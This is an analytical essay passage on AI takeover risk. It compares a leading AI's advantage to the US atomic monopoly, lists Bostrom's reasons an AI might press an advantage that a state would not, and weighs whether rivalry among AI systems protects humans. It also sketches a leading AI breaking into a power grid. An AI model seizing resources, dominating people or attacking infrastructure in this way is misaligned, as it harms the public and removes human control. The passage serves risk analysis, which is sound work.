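The United States was in a similar position with a far more destructive technology. It was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949, yet it did not conquer the Soviet Union or stop it from building its own.

One explanation, which Wu (2022) gives in *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, is that the United States' lead over the Soviet Union was too small to let it dominate. The United States had only about ten bombs in 1946 and around 200 by 1949, while the Soviet Union had a huge army in eastern Europe. The American monopoly did not deter Stalin from blockading West Berlin in 1948. Wu adds that almost seven years passed between the discovery of nuclear fission and the first bomb, and that rivals can use such delays to prepare. They need only enough strength to resist, which usually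 takes less time to build than enough to dominate.

The other explanation is that American leaders chose not to press their advantage. In 1946 they proposed putting atomic energy under international control, but the Soviet Union rejected the plan. Kokotajlo similarly imagines that people with a well-behaved, very advanced AI might use it to help the United Nations enforce a ban on dangerous projects rather than to rule the world.

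Bostrom thinks an AI might be less restrained than a state, for reasons that Wu summarises:

- People often want only so much of something. A president whose country is already safe and rich may see little to gain from conquering another, whereas an AI that wanted as much as possible of something would always gain from more resources.
- People don't always choose whatever promises the best result. Many would refuse to bomb a city even if they thought it would make their country safer.
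- Leaders are often unsure whether an attack would succeed, and a more capable AI might have fewer doubts.
- A state needs its officials, soldiers and allies to cooperate, and some of them may object. An AI made up of many copies with the same goals might not have this problem.

For these reasons, an AI might use an advantage that a government would leave unused, but each reason depends on how people build the system. Developers might give it limited goals or a strong aversion to violence. It might also be unsure whether a rival had made secret progress, which Wu mentions as one reason a leading AI might fail to stop its competitors.

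### When rivalry protects people

People might lose control even if no single AI system dominated. Carlsmith points out that no one person or institution rules the world, yet chimpanzees have no say in how people run it. Many AI systems could likewise compete and bargain with one another while leaving people out.

Colonial history gives a human example of power split among rivals. The great powers of 1910 kept one another from ruling the world, but they had already divided most of Africa among themselves. Their rivalry sometimes helped a weaker country. Siam, now Thailand, lost territory to both Britain and France but stayed independent, partly because each preferred a buffer between their colonies.

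Wu expects rivalry between AI systems to protect people in much the same way. One system might stop another from exterminating humanity if it thought the other would gain more from doing so. Wu considers extinction much less likely with several competing systems than with one, and thinks people might even regain some power. This is plausible, but the protection would be weak. People would survive because it suited the systems, and would have little say if the systems later reached an agreement that harmed them.

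People would be safer if some of the strongest systems were working for them. Those systems could check the leader's work, look for hidden flaws and help defend power stations and banks. They would have to be close enough to the leader in ability to understand its work, and free of its faults. Distillation might keep rivals close in ability but also pass on those faults, making them less useful as independent checks.

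Rival systems may also be too slow to stop the leading one. Suppose the leading system finds a flaw that lets it into a country's power grid, and the next best system needs four months to find the same flaw. If the leading system can do its damage in a week, the second will be too late. The grid's operators would need protection that works even against flaws they don't know about, such as the ability to disconnect their controls from the internet.

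Close rivalry does much less to protect people from destruction than from domination. If attacking is easier than defending, ten equally capable systems are ten possible attackers. Rivalry also adds to the pressure to take risks and hand decisions to AI. A small gap between the leaders might make an agreement to slow down easier to reach, because neither side could expect to win outright. But either side could then take the lead by cheating for a few months, so each would need a reliable way to check on the other.
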